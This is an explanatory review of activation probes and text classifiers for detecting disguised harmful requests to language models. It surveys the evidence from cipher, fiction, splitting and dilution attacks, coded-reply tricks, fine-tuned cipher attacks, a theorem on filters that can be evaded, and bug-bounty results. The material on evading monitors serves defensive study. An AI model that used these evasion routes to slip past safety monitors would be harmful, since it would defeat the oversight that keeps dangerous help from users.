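# Activation monitors and text classifiers for detecting disguised harmful requests to language models

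## What each monitor reads, and how disguise affects it

Developers train language models like Claude and Gemini to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. This training is unreliable, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Developers therefore add monitors that screen exchanges with the model and flag or block the harmful ones.

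A text classifier is a separate model that judges the text of the prompt, the reply or both. An activation monitor reads the numbers that the language model computes as it processes that text. Someone who expects a monitor may disguise a harmful request by writing it in cipher, wrapping it in a story or burying it in pages of harmless material. Such disguises change the text a great deal but may change the model's internal numbers much less. Researchers disagree about whether this gives activation monitors an advantage.

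### One exchange, step by step

Software first splits a user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes a change from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the change to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so each token in the reply also has activations.

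An input classifier reads the prompt before the reply begins, and an output-only classifier reads the reply without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system built around an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then judges the reply a batch of tokens at a time, with the prompt still in view. All three kinds are typically guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text. A guard model has to work out what the words mean using its own abilities, which may be weaker than those of the model it protects. In one version of Anthropic's system, classifiers no larger than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4.

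A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the protected model has already computed. Developers can choose which layers it reads and for which part of the exchange. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only while it processes the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues read every layer, through both the prompt and the reply. These differences make some comparisons between probes and text classifiers hard to interpret. If the probe read only the prompt and the classifier read the whole exchange, the classifier may have done better because it had the reply.

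A newer method, self-assessment, falls between the two kinds of monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the conversation. The model writes its verdict as text, but produces it from internal states it has already computed and stored. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both monitors missed.

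### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number and p is the estimated probability that the content is harmful. The product w · h measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. Adding b shifts the score up or down, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe on one layer therefore has only one adjustable number for each entry in the activation, plus b. It can separate harmful from harmless content only if their activations already differ along a single direction.

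To find w and b, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations and adjust w and b until p is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The prompts included some in cipher, in other languages and inside known jailbreak templates. They trained text classifiers on the same data, so their comparison is between monitors that had the same training examples but read different inputs.

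The formula gives a score for each token, and the monitor must combine these scores into one verdict on the prompt. Both the mean and the maximum can mislead on long inputs. Suppose that a harmful request of 50 tokens scores +4 per token before the sigmoid, and that 9,950 tokens of harmless padding score −2. The mean is −1.97, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 12%, almost exactly what the padding would get alone. The maximum is +4, or 98%, but a single stray token can determine it. If one harmless token in a million reached +4 by chance, and these errors were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts of about that length. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compromised by smoothing the scores with a moving average along the text and taking the maximum of the smoothed values, so that a short run of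 suspicious tokens counts and an isolated spike counts for less.

### Four ways to disguise a request

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorted jailbreaks into seven families after 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, in two-hour sessions. Several of the families, such as persuasion and false claims of administrator rights, pressure the model but leave the harmful request undisguised, so they make refusal less likely without making detection much harder. The disguises that matter for a monitor hide the harmful content itself, in four broad ways.

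Surface obfuscation changes how a request is written but keeps its meaning. The user may encode the request, swap letters for look-alike characters, break words apart or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. A classifier that has never seen the encoding may be unable to interpret the result. The protected model has to decode the request to answer it, so its layers must at some point represent the original request, or enough of it. However, the model may spell out the hidden text at the start of its reply instead of decoding it while reading the prompt, in which case the prompt's activations contain little for a probe to detect.

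Obfuscation also has a drawback for the attacker, because a model reasons less well while decoding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this with two attacks that scattered the request and garbled the reply. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without the attacks, 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks already suggested that attackers could look for disguises that reduce accuracy less. A later paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), reports a less reassuring result for newer systems, as its title indicates.

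Narrative disguise leaves the writing fluent, with no letter-level encoding, but changes the request's apparent purpose. The user may claim that a character in a novel or a researcher needs the information, or may pose a riddle in which innocent things stand for dangerous ones. To give the attacker a useful answer, the model must map the story onto real facts, but it need not recognize that those facts are dangerous. Plain understatement works similarly. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent fixed. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 when the aim was only implied.

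When experimenters rewrite a harmful request as a story, the result may be harmless, and letting it through is then not an error by the monitor. Kramár and colleagues therefore checked that the reply to each disguised prompt was harmful.

Attackers can disguise the reply as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that users could instruct a model to give sensitive chemicals innocent names throughout its answer. An output-only classifier then sees something like a recipe, because the user defines the substitutions in the prompt. This weakness led them to the exchange classifier, which had a lower rate of serious failures in their tests.

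Splitting divides a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. The parts may be scattered through a single prompt, for example as fragments in a long piece of computer code, or sent over several turns of a conversation. No single token or message carries the harm until the model puts the parts together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that single-prompt attacks of this kind often became detectable only after the model had begun to respond and reassemble the fragments. When the parts are spread over several turns, the monitor has to judge the whole conversation. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) accordingly defines a monitor as a rule that labels the entire history safe or risky before each reply. Even that fails if the attacker spreads the parts over separate conversations, because probes and text classifiers have access only to the current one.

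Dilution, the crudest of the four disguises, surrounds the request with thousands of tokens of harmless text. The request itself may stay in plain words, and the model only has to find it and act on it. The monitor has difficulty because the request is a small share of the text, as in the calculation with the mean above. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tests dilution separately from obfuscation, with up to 16,000 tokens of filler before, after or around the request. Many studies do not separate such factors. Multi-turn attacks, for example, are also longer than single-turn ones, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that researchers have rarely separated the effect of the staging from the effect of the added length.

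The students' results give a rough idea of how well such methods worked on one weak model, Minerva-7B. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 9.4% of the conversations that used them, and role play and fiction in 15.1%, compared with 6.4% for requests with no technique. The low rate for obfuscation may be due more to Minerva-7B than to ciphers, since a small model may be unable to decode them, and more disguises become usable as models improve.

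### Measuring a monitor when harm is rare

A monitor gives each exchange a score and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raises both. Developers usually fix the false positive rate first, by choosing a threshold that flags a set fraction of ordinary conversations, and then measure the true positive rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose a threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

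The fraction has to be that small because harmful exchanges are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1% flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, with the true positive rate held at 95%. This is generous, since a real monitor would catch fewer harmful exchanges as its threshold rose.

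| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector that follows activations from layer to layer, and reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven test sets. That could still mean 15,000 false alarms in the example. The code and arithmetic sets, on which the detector made no errors, also lower the average. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that is probably closer to everyday use, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of prompts.

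How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's production system, which refused flagged requests, flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial. The company made Claude Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters more sensitive, but flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic's early data showed such fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users asking about lab results or symptoms were among those affected, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They gave the least weight to false alarms on hard negatives,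 which are harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks.

Many papers summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be of no practical use. Suppose every harmful request scores above 95% of harmless ones and below the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, yet the monitor catches nothing at any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of harmless requests. Karne measured a similar problem in a linear probe, which had an AUROC of 0.91 on the most softly worded requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 43% of those requests, and only 21% of the ones the model would answer.

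Cunningham, Peng and colleagues prefer a log-space AUROC, which is the area under the curve when the true positive rate is plotted against the logarithm of the false positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%. False positive rates between 0.1% and 1% take up half the horizontal axis on this plot, compared with less than a hundredth on the ordinary curve. If the area is scaled to run from 0 to 1, guessing scores about 0.02 rather than the ordinary 0.5, so values on the two measures are not comparable.

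F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, can mislead in the same way as AUROC. In the tests in *Iris Content Guard* (2026), two text classifiers had nearly equal F1 scores on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, the first caught 78.6% of the requests and the second 46.6%. The second gave most items a score close to 0 or 1, so its scores did little to separate clear violations from borderline cases.

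A threshold that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar wording. A probe on a Llama model, with its threshold unchanged from an easier test, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The probe may still have ranked the requests reasonably, since a harmful request can score above its harmless partner when both exceed the threshold. But a toxicologist with a harmless question would still get no answer.

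### Three views

Supporters of activation monitors argue that a model must recover the meaning of a disguised request to act on it, so that meaning must be present inside the model whatever the text looks like. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes one such method as independent of language and able to detect malicious intent in prompts altered to evade filters. This argument has a gap, because a model may recover what a request asks for without representing it as harmful, or may represent the harm in a form that a probe trained on different data does not detect.

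The main argument for text classifiers is that more capable models are better at spotting misuse. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* takes this position and recommends using stronger general models as monitors. A strong classifier can decode a cipher, follow a metaphor and compare the reply with the prompt. However, it costs far more to run than a probe, and a smaller, cheaper classifier loses part of the advantage.

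Large developers mostly use both kinds of monitor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each built cascades, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to a language model. A false alarm from the probe then leads to extra computation instead of a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be much lower. But as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out, if a disguise makes the probe confident that a prompt is harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger classifier.

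## The case for reading activations

The case for activation monitors starts from the idea that a model must decode a disguised request to answer it. Anthropic made a related argument when it announced its newer classifiers, writing that an attacker can use a prompt to manipulate Claude's final output but has much more trouble manipulating the internal representations behind it, which makes probes "harder to fool".

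Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) argue in *Safety Beyond the Interface* that a text filter works with the same text as the attacker, who can keep rewording a prompt until it looks innocent. Someone using the model through a chat window has no access to its activations. Their probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, scored an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, but they used only the dataset's prompts without jailbreaks, so the score does not show how well the probe detects disguised requests.

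An older form of the argument concerns deception by the model itself. Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they meet a trigger, suggested that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception. This argument only partly applies to disguised requests, because a deceptive model has some representation of what it is doing, but a user with a good cover story may hide the harm from the model as well as from the monitor.

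The case for probes depends on three claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

- The model decodes the disguised request.
- The harm in the decoded request lies along a direction that a simple probe can read.
- A probe trained on ordinary prompts still finds that direction when the prompt is in disguise.

There is fair evidence that models decode the meaning of a request as they process it. Earlier research on transformers found that the first layers mostly represent spelling and punctuation, while later layers assemble meaning. Consistent with this, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that, in a sample of 500 prompts, the average harmful prompt moved steadily further along the harmfulness direction from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average harmless prompt stayed close to zero. Because these are averages over a mixed sample, they don't show whether disguised requests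 move as far as plain ones.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a stable linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models from four families, which is evidence that a simple probe can detect harmful intent. A hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to fit the direction. It was present even in models whose refusal behaviour had been removed, so it does not depend on the model's willingness to refuse. The paper leaves attacks, multi-turn conversations and languages other than English for later work, which are the conditions where disguise matters.

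The last of the three claims is that a probe still works when the prompt is disguised. This claim is the least certain, and most of the experiments below are relevant to it.

### What a faster filter cannot detect

A text classifier is normally much cheaper to run than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this saving can leave a gap that no training of the classifier will close. Their main theorem starts from any generator G of innocent prompts, provided that its prompts are varied enough. There then exist an adversarial generator G′, which takes about as long to run as G, and a language model M′ with two properties:

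- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
- No prompt filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s for sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The attacker chooses two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The key to the message comes from

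r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder when r, squared t times in succession, is divided by n. As far as cryptographers know, someone who has only n and r must do the squarings one after another, and extra processors do not help. The attacker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the attacker needs roughly 3,000 multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

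The puzzle must also look like an ordinary prompt. Language models choose each token partly at random, and Ball and colleagues designed a sampling method that lets anyone who has G recover the random bits that produced a text. G′ runs G with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random bits. The puzzle and the encrypted request both look random, so the prompt reads like any other from G. M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

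The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, so the result does not cover a text classifier as powerful as the model it guards. Ball and colleagues reply that a developer who had such a classifier and trusted it could use it in place of the model. This reply is strong when the model itself is under suspicion, as in their set-up, but weaker when the developer mainly distrusts the users and could assign a second copy of the same model to check their prompts.

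The theorem also proves only that some such model exists. M′ searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which nobody would build a model to do. Ball and colleagues accept that M′ is contrived but point out that similar weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case cost more than $60 million. Still, a real transformer has a fixed number of layers and could not do a billion successive squarings while reading a prompt. It would have to write out the steps or call a tool, and a text monitor that checked those steps or the tool's output might then detect the decoded request.

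Two further theorems apply even to filters more powerful than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter that runs in polynomial time can detect the harmful prompts.

Another theorem covers filters that read the reply along with the prompt. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. The harm is hidden behind a puzzle that no efficient program can solve. This might describe a business plan whose damage appears only when a company carries it out, but it poorly describes a request for weapon instructions, because the user has to be able to read the reply.

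Ball and colleagues prove in their main theorem that filters without access to the model's internals can fail, so the theorem does not cover probes. A probe would probably do well against the construction in their proof, because M′ decrypts the request and then runs an ordinary model on it. A probe on that ordinary model would read the activations of a plainly worded harmful prompt. But they do not prove that a monitor with access to the internals succeeds, and the proof does not rule out a model that holds the decoded request in a form too complicated for a small probe.

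In practice, the theorem supports only the claim that a protected model may be able to decode disguises that a weaker guard model cannot. Experiments are needed to show whether a probe catches those disguises.

### Ciphers taught by fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. An attacker can use harmless examples to teach the model a private cipher, and then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. The model still refuses the same questions in plain English, and a filter that screens the training data can't decode the enciphered examples.

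Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a benchmark called CIFR around this attack. They used Llama 3.1 70B, because smaller models reasoned too poorly in cipher to be dangerous, and made a separate fine-tuned copy for each of seven ciphers:

- The three Walnut ciphers swap letters according to a shuffled alphabet.
- ASCII and keyed Polybius turn each letter into a number.
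- StartSpeak and EndSpeak hide the message in verse, as the first or last word of each line.

Two stronger ciphers were excluded because the fine-tuned model could not write harmful answers in them. Other copies of the model learned harmless tasks, such as answering general questions or predicting what proteins do.

The probe was linear and read one middle layer at the last token of the input. Youstra and colleagues trained it on activations from several fine-tuned copies, including four cipher copies, and held out the remaining three ciphers for testing. They compared it with three text-based monitors. One was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024, instructed to look for encoded messages. Another was the fine-tuned model itself, asked to judge the input. The last was OpenAI's moderation API, a small classifier that scores text for several kinds of harm. All the cipher prompts in the test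 were harmful, so the accuracies below are true positive rates.

| Cipher | Used to train the probe? | Probe | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned model judging its input | Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Walnut50 | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Walnut51 | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| StartSpeak | Yes | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 0.000 |
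| Walnut52 | No | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| EndSpeak | No | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.002 |
| Keyed Polybius | No | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The probe outperforms Claude Sonnet only on the two verse ciphers. The other ciphers produce messages that look like gibberish, and a monitor told to flag encoded text only needs to notice that. Claude Sonnet did slightly better on Walnut52, which the probe was not trained on. The verse ciphers are harder because a poem does not look like encoded text. They are also the best evidence here for probes, since the probe caught 99.3% of the EndSpeak prompts even though it was not trained on that cipher.

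But CIFR contains no harmless prompts in cipher. Youstra and colleagues did not define harmless use of the cipher models, and they took their harmless prompts, all in ordinary text, from the other copies of the model. A probe that detected the cipher, or traces of the cipher training in the model, would therefore score as well in the cipher tests as one that detected the harm.

The probe must do more than detect ciphers, because it also scored between 0.996 and 1.000 on the harmless copies, where the test mixed ordinary questions with plainly worded harmful ones. But it could still be combining two separate skills, recognising plain harm and recognising ciphers. The held-out ciphers do not rule this out. EndSpeak and StartSpeak both produce short lines of machine-written verse, so a probe could have learned to recognise one from the other. Keyed Polybius counts as an unseen family, but it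 turns letters into numbers, as ASCII does.

This may not matter much to a company that sells fine-tuning. Few honest customers need a model that converses in a secret code, so the company could tolerate flagging every enciphered message. It matters a good deal for the decoding argument, which is about meaning. Chatbot users also send encoded text for harmless reasons, such as puzzles, programming and security work.

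The effect of the training data is similarly ambiguous. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers, and adding a single cipher family to its training data improved it greatly. Youstra and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents harm independently of the encryption. But every added example was both enciphered and harmful, so the probe may instead have learned to treat enciphered text as harmful.

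### The same probes before and after a model learns a cipher

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of decoding. The researchers trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons on an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, then enciphered the users' messages in five ways. Three of the ciphers, ASCII, keyed Polybius and Walnut50, were also used in CIFR, and the other two rearranged the letters within each word. The unmodified model could read none of them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations in each cipher and on examples explaining the rules, and applied the original probes without retraining them.

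Before the model learned the ciphers, the probes had AUROCs of 57% to 67%, not far above guessing. Afterwards the AUROCs were 96% to 99%, compared with 99.9% for one of the probes on plain text. The ciphers and probes were the same both times, and only the model's ability to read the ciphers had changed. This is good evidence that a probe depends on the model decoding the text. Since a model can hardly answer a request it cannot read, it also suggests that a probe's failure on an unreadable cipher does little harm.

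He and colleagues do not explicitly state that they enciphered the harmless messages too. The scores before fine-tuning suggest that the probes were not simply reacting to the cipher, because the text was just as heavily enciphered then and the probes could barely separate harmful from harmless messages. Fine-tuning may still have given the model a new internal marker for enciphered text, which the probes then picked up. Testing the probes on matched harmless messages in the same cipher would rule this out.

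These AUROCs may also overstate the probes' performance. In the study's ordinary biology tests with the same Llama model, the main probe averaged an AUROC of 98.2% but only 82.2% on log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false positive rates. He and colleagues do not report the log-space figure for the ciphers.

These results seem to conflict with CIFR, where a probe trained on plain text did not work well on ciphers. This may be partly because the studies measure success differently. Suppose a probe scores plain harmful prompts at about +4 and plain harmless ones at about −4, with a threshold of 0, and a cipher lowers these scores to −1 and −6. The probe would then flag nothing, which CIFR would record as complete failure. But every harmful prompt would still score higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC would be perfect and He and colleagues would record complete success.

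The probes were also trained differently. The biology data from He and colleagues included attacks that scatter the request or garble the reply, so their probes had been trained on some disguises, though not these ciphers. Youstra and colleagues found that including one family of ciphers in the training data was enough to produce most of the improvement, so training on those other disguises may have helped.

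Two other differences could matter. The CIFR probe read a single token at one layer, while the probes from He and colleagues read every token at all layers and could detect a signal wherever it appeared. CIFR's attackers also trained the model to comply with harmful requests in cipher, which may have changed how the model represents those requests. Youstra and colleagues could detect harm along at least 100 separate directions, so a probe fitted to plain text might rely on directions that the attack disturbs.

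One experiment that could help to distinguish these explanations is to train a probe and set its threshold on plain text alone, then apply both to harmful and harmless prompts in the same cipher. Neither study includes this experiment. Until someone runs it, the safer reading is that a model's activations can separate harmful from harmless prompts once the model can read the cipher, but a developer should not expect a probe and threshold from plain text to work unchanged on enciphered text.

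### Choosing a layer that represents meaning

If some layers represent meaning in much the same way whatever the language, a probe on those layers should need fewer examples of each disguise. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for such layers before training any classifier. They gave Llama 3.3 70B sentences in English and in translation, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed for every layer

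U = (average similarity of a sentence to its own translation) − (average similarity of a sentence to translations of other sentences).

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. U subtracts the average similarity of mismatched pairs from that of matching pairs because at some layers all sentences may have similar activations, in which case a high similarity between translations would mean nothing. If matching pairs averaged 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.5, U would be 0.3.

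For natural languages, U peaked at layer 57, about two thirds of the way through the model. It was much lower for ciphers, so the model's representation of an enciphered sentence was much less similar to that of the English original. Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network classifier on activations from layer 57, using 2,800 English examples translated into other languages and ciphers. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, the classifier averaged 73.4% accuracy at layer 57, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer.

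The main results cover 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, about half of which the classifier had seen in training. The classifier averaged 86.22% accuracy on the natural languages and 73.06% on the ciphers, most of which shift the alphabet by a few letters. PolyGuard and AegisGuard were the strongest of the guard models that Verma and colleagues ran on the same translated tests. The table uses AegisGuard's stricter version.

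| Monitor | Widely used languages | Less widely used languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard (activations) | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard (text) | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (text) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

In this table, the activation monitor does best on less widely used languages, PolyGuard on widely used ones, and AegisGuard on ciphers. But the accuracies are hard to interpret because most of the test prompts are harmful. One guard model in the study flagged almost nothing, and it scored close to 0% on five of the seven test sets and about 50% on the other two, averaging 14%. So those five sets contain almost no harmless prompts, and a monitor that flagged everything would average about 86%.

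The 86.22% for natural languages is therefore no better than flagging every prompt, and the result for ciphers is worse. AegisGuard's 83.2% on ciphers may mean only that it flags most text it cannot read, and PolyGuard's 21.3% may mean only that it lets such text through. The two sets with a fair share of harmless text are more informative. On these, averaged over all 73 languages and ciphers, OmniGuard scored 76.7% and 75.1%, PolyGuard 78.3% and 76.5%, and AegisGuard 71.4% and 68.7%. The activation monitor scored slightly below the best text classifier on both sets.

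OmniGuard reached that level with about 103,000 training examples, counting each translation separately, while PolyGuard used 1.91 million. OmniGuard also judged a test set in 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest guard model and 410 for PolyGuard. These results are better evidence for the efficiency of probes than for the claim that disguise affects them less.

Verma and colleagues also compared OmniGuard's accuracy in each language with Llama's ability to tell positive from negative reviews in that language. The two were generally correlated, which is consistent with the decoding argument. In some languages, though, Llama could barely judge the reviews and OmniGuard still scored fairly well on harm. This is surprising if the classifier depends on Llama's understanding of the language, but less surprising on tests where a classifier can get a high score by flagging everything.

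Translation between natural languages is probably the disguise that hinders a probe least. He et al. trained one probe on English exchanges alone and another on the same number of exchanges in many languages. On non-English exchanges, the English-only probe did almost as well as the multilingual one, with an AUROC of 99.66% compared with 99.74%. The harmful examples came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from ordinary chats, so some of both probes' accuracy may reflect differences between the two sources.

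OmniGuard did much worse with a disguise unlike anything in its training. Verma and colleagues trained a version on English only and tested it on prompts rewritten as Python code that stored the words in a list, a stack or a string. They disguised the harmless prompts in the same way, so the classifier could not succeed by flagging all code. Its accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

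The speed of that recovery suggests that the activations already separated the two groups and that the classifier had been using the wrong features. However, the separation may have reflected the type of text rather than harm. The harmful prompts were requests for help and the harmless ones were online comments, and a few examples might be enough to learn that difference.

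## The case for reading the text

A developer can make a text classifier as capable as the job requires. The classifier can be larger than the protected model, take time to work out what a message means, and learn its own definition of harm, whereas a probe detects only what the protected model represents. The filtering theorem of Ball and colleagues also does not apply to a classifier as powerful as the protected model.

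This independence matters most when the protected model follows a disguised request without representing it as dangerous, because a probe then has little to detect. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from written rules. For example, the rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A classifier trained this way can learn to flag a topic that the protected model treats as ordinary. But Anthropic makes these classifiers by fine-tuning smaller Claude models, which probably miss some of the same dangers as the larger models.

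Text classifiers also suit companies that cannot see a model's activations. A business that rents a model over the internet usually gets back only text. For *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose chatbots help customers with payments and accounts. Rules on where customer data may go can prevent such a company from using an outside moderation service, so the researchers built a guard from open models that the company could run on its own computers.

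A developer can retrain a text classifier without touching the protected model, whereas a probe must be replaced when the model is. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small guard model that at first missed 67.5% of harmful requests written as if on the wrong keyboard layout. Its training data had included a version of this disguise that differed in only about six letters. After the developers corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the disguised examples, a guard of the same size missed 12.5%. They changed several things at once, so the correction may not explain all of the improvement. The guard wrongly flagged 13.9% of disguised harmless requests in a Russian test, compared with 1.6% of plain ones.

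### Reading the reply beside its prompt

Output-only classifiers fail on coded replies, and better training cannot fix this because they compute a score s(r) from the reply r alone. Suppose a prompt defines "flour" and "sugar" as code for two dangerous chemicals, and the reply explains how to combine flour and sugar. That reply gets the same score as an identical reply to someone baking a cake, so the classifier must block both or neither. An exchange classifier computes s(p, r), where p is the prompt, so it can score the two differently.

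Adding a separate input classifier does not close the gap, because it has to classify the request before the reply exists and may receive only scattered fragments of it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their exchange classifier by taking one trained to judge prompts and applying it to whole exchanges, with no special training method.

They then offered rewards of tens of thousands of dollars to people who could break each system. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

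| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from participants | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 |
| Methods that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find such a method | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

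The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was about half the older system's, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of the two found. If the systems were equally easy to break and every query were independent, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Queries from the same participant are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

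The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. It may matter more that they built the exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and the output-only classifier from a smaller model, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model reading the replies. The argument about coded replies does not depend on these counts, but the estimated size of the benefit does.

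*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a classifier improves when it reads the reply as well as the prompt. A classifier that reads only the prompt has no information about which models will comply. Seven open models answered about 6,000 prompts. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models.

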